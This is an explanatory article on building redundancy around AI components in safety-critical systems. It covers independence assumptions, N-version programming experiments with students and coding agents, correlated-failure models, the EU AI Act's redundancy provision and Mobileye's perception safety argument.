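# Redundancy for AI components: what simpler models and classical algorithms can supply

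## What redundancy requires and why AI components seldom have it

In engineering, redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, so that a single failure does not stop it. Aircraft, nuclear power stations, railway signals and ordinary cars depend on it. Engineers now use artificial intelligence in such systems, mostly to interpret camera images and other sensor data, and they need a second way to perform the AI's function too. This could be another AI model, often a simpler one, or a classical algorithm, which people design from explicit rules, geometry or physics instead of fitting it to data.

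A car's brakes illustrate most of the vocabulary. The pedal pushes fluid through two separate hydraulic circuits, so a leak in one leaves the other working. Each circuit is a channel, one of the parallel components in a redundant system. But both circuits use the same kind of fluid, and if it is old and the driver brakes all the way down a long mountain road, it can boil in both at once, and both fail. This is a common-cause failure, the failure of several channels for one shared reason. A handbrake that pulls on a steel cable needs no fluid. It is weaker and usually acts only on the rear wheels, but it will eventually stop the car. This is an example of diversity, the practice of building channels differently so that they are less likely to share faults. The handbrake is also a backup, a component that takes over from the main one, often only to reach a safe state such as standing still.

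A system with no second means of performing its function has a single channel. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses a single-channel emergency braking system that includes a learned component. If any element in the channel is lost or malfunctions, the whole channel fails, so this design is the weakest for both reliability and safety. Each element must also meet a stricter target than it would in a redundant or diverse design.

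### Copies, comparison and voting

The easiest way to add a second channel is to copy the first. Copies protect well against broken hardware, because hardware breaks more or less at random and two identical circuit boards seldom burn out at the same moment. Software doesn't wear out, but a design fault is present in every copy, and the input that triggers it in one copy triggers it in all of them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes the random failures of hardware, such as a part that malfunctions under radiation, from the systematic failures that come from design. It argues that hardware reliability techniques suit ordinary software badly and machine-learned models even worse. If a neural network has learned to mistake a certain pattern of shadow for open road, it will make that error on every computer that runs it.

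So the channels have to differ. If the outputs of two channels disagree, the comparison reveals that something is wrong but not which channel is at fault, just as two thermometers that read 20 and 35 degrees don't show which one is wrong. A third channel can break the tie, provided that two of the three agree. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the French railway company SNCF and other organisations, explains that a system with two components can detect an error and switch to a safe state, while a system with three can shut out the faulty component and stay in operation. Either way, the system needs an arbiter, the logic that decides which channel to follow when channels disagree.

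### The hoped-for arithmetic

The appeal of a second channel is largely numerical. Let each of two channels have a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000, where this probability is the chance that a component fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together with probability

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000,

or once in 100 million demands. The price is a loss of availability. On a yes/no question the two channels disagree about once in 5,000 demands, twice as often as either one fails, and each time the system has to stop or fall back. Three channels with a majority vote give the wrong answer about three times in 100 million, since any of three pairs can fail together, but the system keeps running through a single failure.

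All of this assumes that the channels fail independently. The chance that channels A and B both fail is the chance that A fails times the chance that B fails *given that A has failed*. If they are independent, that second chance is still 1 in 10,000, but building two channels does not by itself make them independent. If B fails one time in ten when A fails, the pair fails once in 100,000 demands, so adding the second channel makes failure only ten times rarer instead of ten thousand times. Even rare shared causes soon account for most joint failures. If 1% of A's failures have a cause that also brings down B, the pair fails at least once in a million demands, however reliable B is otherwise.

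Even independent channels may fail too often when demands are frequent. Delseny and colleagues convert failures per demand into failures per hour for a system that recognises pedestrians and other obstacles. In a city, with about one obstacle a minute, a model that misses one in 1,000 fails 0.06 times an hour, or once in about 17 hours of driving. Two independent channels that each miss one in 10,000 would together miss about six obstacles in ten million hours, which is still 600 times the failure rate that aviation permits for catastrophic failures.

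### Why testing cannot settle the matter

For a system that must act only occasionally, the reliability target can be a probability of failure on demand. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the example of the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where the required probability was 1 in 1,000. For a system that works continuously, such as aircraft flight control, the target is a failure rate, typically one failure in a billion hours.

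*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains where the billion comes from. Aviation rules require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. For a modern type, that is 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. The target for cars is similar. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the public will want self-driving cars to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than that. At an average of 25 miles an hour, this means one fatal accident every 400 million to 4 billion hours.

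It is impractical for a manufacturer to run the system for that long. A billion hours is about 115,000 years, and testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that, in the absence of other information, a system that has run for a billion hours without a failure has only about an even chance of getting through another billion. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, because a system with failure rate λ gets through *t* hours without failure with probability e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3. Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, came to the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from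 the way failures become less frequent as programmers repair faults, do not remove the need for excessive testing.

Yet regulators do certify computer-controlled aircraft, and the safety record supports their decisions. They can do this because testing is only part of the evidence. The developers first reach a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them, and they set this out as a structured argument. A component is assured when this kind of evidence and argument is strong enough for safety-critical use. Prior confidence then lets engineers conclude more from each hour of testing. If they are 95% sure that the system contains no dangerous faults, a method called conservative Bayesian inference lets them conclude from *n* hours without failure that another 10*n* hours without failure are likely. They also don't need to establish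 confidence for the whole life of the fleet at once. For the first year, with few aircraft in service, confidence in 100,000 hours might be enough, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. Each year of service then supports the claim for the next.

A learned model does not fit this scheme. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of weights adjusted by trial during training, and nobody has a near-complete understanding of the result. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for the tenfold credit.

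This makes the multiplication argument very tempting for AI. Nobody can test a learned model down to one failure in 100 million demands, but by the same rule as above, one in 10,000 takes only about 30,000 trials without a failure. A developer could test two channels separately and multiply. But whoever multiplies is claiming that the two channels fail together no more than once in 100 million demands, and it would take some 300 million trials to check that claim directly. In Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* this is the central objection to software redundancy: experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low rates, and the informal arguments for it are too weak to let anyone adopt it as an axiom. (Where researchers have measured failures of separately written programs, the programs have in fact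 failed together more often than independence predicts.)

### Why the second channel seldom exists

Independence matters only once there are two channels, and for AI the second one is usually missing. Engineers use machine learning where other methods do the job badly. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a study from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, notes that people use neural networks and related systems because they outperform rule-based ones in many areas. According to the 2021 white paper, dissimilarity (its word for diversity) is difficult to ensure for learned components, because engineers generally use machine learning for functions where "no non-ML solution is actually applicable with the same level of performance". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier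 and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that redundant checks are hard to build for complex tasks such as computer vision, where deep neural networks have no straightforward alternative.

The reason for this goes beyond the present state of the art: a classical algorithm needs an explicit rule, and for many of these tasks nobody can write one. Delseny and colleagues give the example of the word "pedestrian". The dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" is closer to what the designers want, but it leads to "human", and no chain of dictionary definitions leads to something a program could look up in an array of pixels. In practice the training data become part of the specification. The lack of an explicit rule also makes it hard to build a guard, a component that checks the main component's output and can block or override it, because the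 guard needs some account of what a right answer is.

What remains is a second channel that is either another AI or a weaker method.

A second AI can differ from the first in several ways, and Delseny and colleagues list what each difference helps with. Different training data help against corrupted or noisy data, and different kinds of model help against the weaknesses of any one kind. Separate software frameworks help against faults in a framework, and separate hardware helps against hardware failure. Feeding the models from different sensors helps where one model has a local weak spot. The white paper gives no way to measure how many common-cause failures these differences prevent, which its contributors call an open challenge. Berghoff and colleagues recommend a similar approach for resisting attackers. Several AI systems run in parallel and either decide by majority vote or respond to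 any disagreement by raising an alarm and switching to a safe fall-back state. Because an input crafted to fool one model often fools others too, they advise using conceptually different models with training sets that overlap as little as possible, though they describe the benefit of this as their "intuition".

A learned monitor is a variation on the same idea. It checks for signs of trouble, such as an input unlike anything in the training data, rather than repeating the main model's task. These signs are imperfect because, as Dario and colleagues explain, a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. The monitor is also learned from training data, so it has the same assurance problem it was meant to solve.

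### The trouble with a weak partner

Now take the weaker method. Suppose an AI answers a yes/no question and errs once in 1,000 cases. Beside it runs a simple method that errs once in 20. To be generous, suppose the errors are fully independent. Out of 100,000 cases, this is what happens on average:

| | Simple method right | Simple method wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 94,905 | 4,995 |
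| AI wrong | 95 | 5 |

The two disagree in 4,995 + 95 = 5,090 cases, about 5.1% of the total. The AI is wrong in 95 of these, about 1.9%, so when a disagreement triggers the alarm, the odds are more than 50 to 1 that the AI was right and the simple method wrong.

If the arbiter always follows the AI when the two channels disagree, the system makes 100 errors, as many as it would without the second channel. If it always follows the simple method, the system makes 5,000. If a second simple method is added, as good as the first and independent of it, and the majority decides, the system makes about 260 errors. That is still worse than the AI alone, because the two simple methods are both wrong, and outvote a correct AI, more often than the AI is wrong. The arbiter would do better to believe the simple methods only if at least three of them, all independent, contradicted the AI. Dario and colleagues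 note that neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong, so the AI's own confidence score may not reliably identify the disagreements that matter.

Still, the simple method carries information. It contradicts the AI in 95 of the AI's 100 errors, so its coverage, the share of the main component's dangerous failures that the second channel can catch, is an excellent 95%. But it also raises 4,995 false alarms alongside the 95 true ones.

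### A narrower task or a cheap safe response

One way out is to ask less of the second channel. A simple method that errs once in 20 on the full question may be very reliable on a part of it. To keep a car from hitting things, a second channel need not tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, or either from a fallen branch. It has to detect that something solid is in the way. This is partial redundancy: the second channel covers only part of the first one's function. Suppose that 40 of the AI's 100 errors consist in missing an obstacle altogether, and that a narrow detector catches 38 of these while raising a false alarm once in 10,000 cases. It then raises about 48 alarms in 100,000 cases, and 38 of them are genuine. An arbiter can act on alarms like that. Coverage, on the other hand, has dropped from 95% to 38%, and 62 errors go through unchecked. (The figures are invented, but the exchange of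 coverage for trustworthy alarms is typical.)

Engineers can also give ordinary software partial redundancy by checking an invariant, a property that must always hold, or by computing the inverse function. For example, they can check a program that extracts square roots by squaring its answer. Delseny and colleagues doubt that these techniques carry over well to AI components. Nobody can reconstruct an image from the label "pedestrian", and the invariants of a street scene are hard to state. Some weak invariants do exist. Dario and colleagues survey several monitors, including one that flags an object if its label changes from one moment to the next or if it suddenly disappears.

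The other option is to leave the second channel as it is and reduce the harm its false alarms do. Suppose the system in the worked example goes to a safe state at every disagreement instead of choosing between the two answers. It then acts on a wrong answer only when both channels are wrong, which happens in 5 cases out of 100,000 instead of 100. It also stops 5,090 times, or about 54 times for every error it avoids. If a stop prevents the harm completely, this is worthwhile whenever an error does more than 54 times as much harm as a stop. A machine that sorts parcels and sets the doubtful ones aside for a person to check easily meets that condition. A car that brakes hard at one decision in twenty does not, because hard braking on a motorway is itself dangerous. An aircraft in flight has no safe state equivalent to standing still.

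The Simplex architecture combines both ideas. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it, an unverified high-performance controller runs alongside a simple, verifiable one. When the system approaches an unsafe region, the simple controller takes over. It can perform much worse, as long as it keeps the system safe. The switch depends on detecting that approach. An ordinary instrument can do this when the limit is on speed or altitude. It is much harder when the danger depends on what lies on the road ahead, and in many designs the guard that triggers the switch would itself need learned perception.

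### Redundancy in the EU AI Act

European law mentions redundancy for AI but lets developers choose whether to use it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers to make high-risk AI systems "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies. (High-risk is a legal category that includes certain biometric systems and AI in regulated products.) Developers may achieve this robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur, which amounts to a simple safe response. Article 15 doesn't require a second channel, set a failure rate or require channels to be diverse, so on its plain wording two copies of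 the same network would seem to count as redundancy.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The whole Act was originally due to apply by August 2027, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed the timetable. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products of Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but developers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

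These dates affect cars and aircraft only indirectly. The laws on vehicles and civil aviation are listed in Section B of *Annex I*, and under *Article 2* of the Act, Article 15 does not apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by those laws. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery into Section B and instructed the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The Commission's duty is looser in aviation, where it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it makes rules on AI safety components.

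## Separately written programs that fail on the same inputs

In the late 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, hoping that the versions will fail independently. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer. Related designs with two programs were in service by the mid-1980s. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

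Advocates of running several versions of a program and voting on their outputs assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Some were so confident of this that they expected to save on testing, because the vote would mask any remaining faults. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They suspected that people working on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes, even when they work alone. So they gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine. Each student wrote the "Launch Interceptor" program, part of a simple anti-missile system.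 The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a group of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and determines from the results whether to launch an interceptor. Each run yields 241 yes/no values, and Knight and Leveson counted a run as a failure if the program crashed or got any of them wrong.

The experimenters tried to keep the programs separate. They first rewrote the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it. The students all wrote in Pascal, were told not to discuss the work, and emailed their questions. Each received 15 worked examples for debugging. A finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each program was tested on a different 200, because a common test might have removed the same faults from all of them and hidden the shared failures under study.

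All 27 programs then ran on the same million random cases. Knight and Leveson compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases in the earlier experiment. Each case represents an unusual event on the radar. If such events happened every ten minutes, a million would take about 20 years.

Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The worst failed 9,656 times, or in about 1% of cases. But they often failed together:

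| Programs failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of test cases | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

In total, there were 1,255 joint failures. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog. Knight and Leveson measured the gap as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts. Their z-score was 100.51, and a score above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

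Some individual pairs were even further from independence. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. Independent failures would have coincided about twice in the million cases, but these coincided 325 times. Another Virginia program failed only 71 times, and the same two Irvine programs also failed on every one of those inputs.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and by their preliminary analysis about half involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding makes it wrong in borderline cases. Another shared fault was in the check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student left out one of the two possibilities.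 This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The students made these mistakes because they had the same gaps in their mathematics, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either one.

Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) reports that many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. The same kind of input exposed these faults.

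### The same task for coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code by itself. They used five agent systems running 23 models in total, and asked every model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations. The agents received the 1986 specification word for word and had one attempt at the entry test, which again had 200 cases. Of the 69 configurations, 48 passed, 12 failed to produce the required program, five produced programs that crashed at once, and four gave a wrong answer.

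On the million test cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent (z-score 29.20). The worst program is involved in about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. This inflates the prediction and makes the correlation look milder than in 1986, with 3.7 times the expected number of joint failures instead of ten times. The gap is far larger within each language. Ron and colleagues calculated 23.97 expected joint failures among the Python programs, 4.91 among the Rust programs and 2.70 among the Pascal programs, and observed 419 in each.

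The most common mistake, which occurred in all three languages, involved circles. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three, but many agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same for a triangle with no obtuse angle, but the circumcircle is much larger for a long, flat triangle. Suppose two points are 10 units apart and a third is halfway between them, 0.1 units off the line. They fit in a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of about 125, so a program that uses it reports that they don't fit. A program with a fault like this could easily pass the entry test, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random cases about 92% of the time.

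A smaller group of failures came from the specification, which did not say how to measure an angle in two other conditions. The two possible readings agree in exact arithmetic but not under the limited-precision comparison that the task prescribes, and one Gemini model's programs used a different reading from the reference program. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle failures, but the circle mistake, a plausible shortcut in geometry, looks more like the students' errors.

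Changing the programming language or the agent system did little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues looked at pairs in which both programs had failed at least once. Among pairs written in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems (55%), compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%). Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, had similarly found that the choice of language had little to do with the faults that human programmers' programs shared. Shared failures across languages are unsurprising if the mistakes are about geometry, which is the same in every language. Among the agent systems, the exception was OpenAI's Codex, whose 11 admitted programs had no failures.

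Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and had each group decide by majority vote. A triple failed 130.99 times on average, compared with 387.44 for a single program. Sixty-eight percent of the triples (11,844) had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

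Voting gave little protection against the shared failures. The published counts fit a simple pattern in which 18 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs (two of them fail on others too) and a separate pair of programs shares ten more failures. Faulty programs then win the vote in any triple that contains at least two of the 18, or both members of the pair. There are exactly 5,452 such triples, the same as the number that failed at least once. A random program has a 38% chance of being one of the 18, and a random triple has a 31% chance of containing at least two of them. Voting is very good at suppressing the one bad program, which accounts for more than half of all the individual failures. Without that program, the averages would be about 173 failures for single programs and 123 for triples.

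Where stopping is safe, running two programs and stopping the system whenever they disagree is simpler and works better. Only 154 of the 1,128 possible pairs (14%) share any failures, so most pairs would catch every error.

### Why working apart does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically why this happens. Their model assumes that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of flight-control software, where landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in perfect weather.

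The difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), is the share of programs that fail on it, out of all the programs people might write for a given specification. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input is the average difficulty, E[θ], weighting each input by how often it occurs in use.

Next pick two programs, independently of each other, and keep the input fixed. Each fails with probability θ(*x*), and neither choice affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². In use the input varies as well, so the last step is to average over the inputs:

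P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. It is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and the average pair fails together more often than it would if failures were independent.

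For example, suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of 0. A single program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. Multiplying the two failure rates gives 0.000001, which is 100 times too low. The difference, 0.000099, is the variance of the difficulty. The product is too low because the first program fails only on the difficult inputs, and on those the second program fails one time in ten, compared with one time in 1,000 across all inputs.

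The same average failure rate can go with very different results for the pair:

| How difficulty is spread | One program fails | Both programs fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All inputs have θ = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% of inputs have θ = 0.1, the rest 0 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% of inputs have θ = 1, the rest 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the last row every program fails on the same inputs, and the second program is worthless.

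The programmers in this model are completely isolated, without even a textbook in common, yet their programs still fail together. Separating teams further therefore can't make their failures independent, though letting them copy from each other would lead to more shared failures.

The model also covers majority voting. With three programs and the difficulties in the example, at least two fail on a difficult input with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Over all inputs, the triple fails with probability 0.00028, so a single program fails about 3.6 times as often. But voting makes failure more likely on inputs where most programs fail. At a difficulty of 0.7, a triple gives the wrong answer 78% of the time, and adding more programs raises that probability further.

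All these results are averages over the programs that might have been written. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that a particular pair may do much better or worse than average. Some voting triples from Knight and Leveson's 27 programs were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A developer also can't look up θ for a new task, because estimating it takes many separately written programs.

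### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the developers make the two programs by different methods, A and B. Each method then has its own difficulties, θ_A(*x*) and θ_B(*x*), and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

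P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easier for B. A negative covariance makes the pair more reliable than it would be if A and B failed independently.

Suppose that each method has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of inputs, as before. If these two sets of inputs don't overlap, the programs never fail together. But a small overlap is enough to lose this advantage. If a tenth of A's difficult inputs are also difficult for B, the pair fails with probability 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001. That is a tenth of the probability for two programs made by method A, but ten times what it would be if the programs failed independently.

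This is the theoretical case for pairing an AI with a classical algorithm. Two neural networks trained on similar data are like two programs from the same pool, and separately trained models do make many of the same errors. A procedure based on geometry or physics works differently, so it may well fail on different inputs.

The classical algorithm is usually also the less reliable of the two, and the formula shows when that matters. Let the AI have the difficulties of method A, so that it fails with probability 0.001 and a pair of such AIs with probability 0.0001. Now replace the second AI with a classical algorithm that errs once in 20 cases, independently of the AI, like the simple method in the earlier example. The new pair fails with probability 0.00005, half as often as the two AIs. If the algorithm fails on 20% of inputs, the figure is 0.0002, and a second AI would have been the better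 partner. Littlewood and colleagues give the same warning about choosing the most different method without regard to its reliability. What counts is how often the classical algorithm succeeds on the inputs that defeat the AI, in other words its coverage. (The calculation assumes that either channel alone can trigger a safe response, and it leaves out the false alarms that a weak channel raises.)

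Under majority voting, three programs written by different methods can fail more often than three written by the same method. Suppose that three rare kinds of input, R1, R2 and R3, each make up 0.5% of inputs. Programs written by method A always fail on R1 and R2, those by method B on R2 and R3, and those by method C on R1 and R3, so each program fails on 1% of inputs. A system with one program from each method fails on 1.5%, because two of its three programs fail on every rare input. A system with three programs written by method A would fail on only 1%. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the methods in a majority-voting system.

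Negative correlation does occur in real programs. Bishop describes an experiment on nuclear reactor protection programs written by teams in England, Norway and Finland. The experimenters could switch individual faults on and off, so they measured how often each pair of faults caused a joint failure. Depending on the pair, this happened anywhere from far more often to far less often than it would if the failures were independent. In the strongly negative cases, a fault in one program could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and a fault in the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two faults could never cause errors on the same input.

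Finding two programs whose failures are negatively correlated is much easier after they are written than promising such a pair in advance. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation for a real system. They extended this caution to channels that use different sensors and physical principles. Such channels avoid many shared hardware failures, but their designers may still find the same situations hard, so any claim of low correlation needs positive evidence.

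### Whether correlated programs are worth having

The 1986 result started a long dispute. Avizienis and several of his former students at UCLA objected that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually for it to count as N-version programming, that 200 cases were too few for an acceptance test, and that the short specification left little room for the programs to differ. In the UCLA group's own experiment, six programs for a flight-control task had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

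Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had counted matching faults instead of joint failures and had not tested for independence. They also argued that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programmers had less room to differ. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had since tested 20 programs for an inertial guidance system and also rejected independence. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, the program by a student with more than ten years of professional experience had failed on some of the same inputs as the program by a student with none. The Shape of Code points out that later studies with human programmers found lower error rates, so inexperience may have raised the number of failures, but it does not explain joint failures among coding agents.

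Bishop raised a different objection, which also applies to the 2026 experiment because it uses the same specification. Many of the launch conditions are true if at least one suitable group of points meets a certain test. If a program misjudges one group but another meets the test, the answer is still right and the error stays hidden. Errors show only when no other group meets the test, and then they can show in all the programs at once. By Bishop's analysis, this masking alone could make joint failures 10 or 100 times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently, so the task may be close to a worst case. Masking cannot be the whole explanation, because the NASA guidance programs had little scope for it and their joint failures still limited the benefit of voting.

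Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for one task, and they advised against using the method in crucial systems until there was more evidence. Others, particularly in the United States, cited the result as a reason to avoid diverse software altogether.

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several ordinary programs can be a better choice than one excellent program even if their failures are not independent. Knight and Leveson's own data support him. The average single program failed with probability 0.0007, and the average group of three programs voting on the output failed with probability 0.000037, which is 19 times better. Independent failures would have made it more than 600 times better. Still, to match the group of three, a developer would have to make a single program 19 times more reliable for the cost of writing three,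 and Hatton concluded that even the best practice at the time could not achieve this.

Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch errors in the requirements.

Hatton also expected the advantage of several programs over one to grow as reliability targets rise. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this against two sets of data. They removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time, to imitate better development. The advantage of using three programs together fell at first, from 19 times to 7, and then rose unevenly to as much as 92, which broadly supports Hatton. The NASA programs gave the opposite result. Three programs were 64 times better than one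 in a situation where a single program failed about 6,400 times in a million, but only twice as good in a situation where it failed 38 times in a million.

The gain might shrink because testing can remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the shared ones. In an early German experiment that Bishop reviews, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, the main source of shared faults. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification.

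The coding agents' programs fit this pattern. They failed about half as often as the students' programs, and voting improved them threefold, compared with 19-fold for the students' programs. But the agents strengthen Hatton's case on cost. The cost of extra versions was always a main objection to N-version programming, and an agent can now write one very cheaply, so even a threefold improvement may be worth having.

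## Separately trained and simpler models as checks on one another

Training a second model is usually cheaper than developing a different method, so developers often try to protect one learned model with another. As with separately written programs, the second model's value depends on how often both fail on the same input. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases much of its safety case on the claim that two well-separated perception systems will almost never fail together. *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company, until now only a supplier, plans to run a robotaxi service in a US city, so the claim will soon matter to its own passengers.

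### Mobileye's argument

In 2017, Mobileye's engineers set out the mathematics of combining separately built subsystems. They wanted perception errors to cause no more than one accident in a billion hours of driving, a rate too low to verify by test driving. Their design has three subsystems, each built separately around a different technology. Each subsystem classes every possible manoeuvre as safe or unsafe, and the car may carry out a manoeuvre if at least two subsystems class it as safe. The dangerous errors are misses, where the system fails to detect a real object, and ghosts, where it detects an object that isn't there and may make the car brake hard in front of other traffic.

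Suppose each subsystem makes each kind of error with a probability of at most *p* per hour, and any two of them make the same kind of error together at most *c* times as often as they would if they were independent. Three pairs of subsystems can fail, each in two ways, so

P(dangerous error) ≤ 6*cp*²

If *c* is 1, it is enough for each subsystem to make each kind of error less than once in 77,000 hours. The developer can test the subsystems separately, which the engineers estimate takes on the order of 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

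They expected *c* to be small because the sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but can be misled by irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite problem. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. But in such weather a camera tends to miss objects, while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there because its light bounces off particles in the air, so their errors are of different kinds.

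Mobileye now uses two subsystems, and its web page *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The production vehicle combines them, and each subsystem builds its own complete model of the surroundings. The company estimates that this design needs tens of thousands of hours of test data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensor data first. In its account of its safety methodology, Mobileye treats the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, which means that *c* is exactly 1. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) add that a long average time between failures is critical but not sufficient, because a developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks, but this requirement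 doesn't make it any safer to multiply the probabilities.

The result is very sensitive to *c*. Statisticians usually describe how far two channels fail together by the correlation ρ between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. For two channels that each fail with probability *p*,

P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), so *c* = 1 + ρ(1 − *p*)/*p*

If *p* is 1 in 77,000, a correlation of only 0.01 makes *c* about 770. The guarantee then weakens from one dangerous error in a billion hours to one in 1.3 million hours.

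### Measured correlations between neural networks

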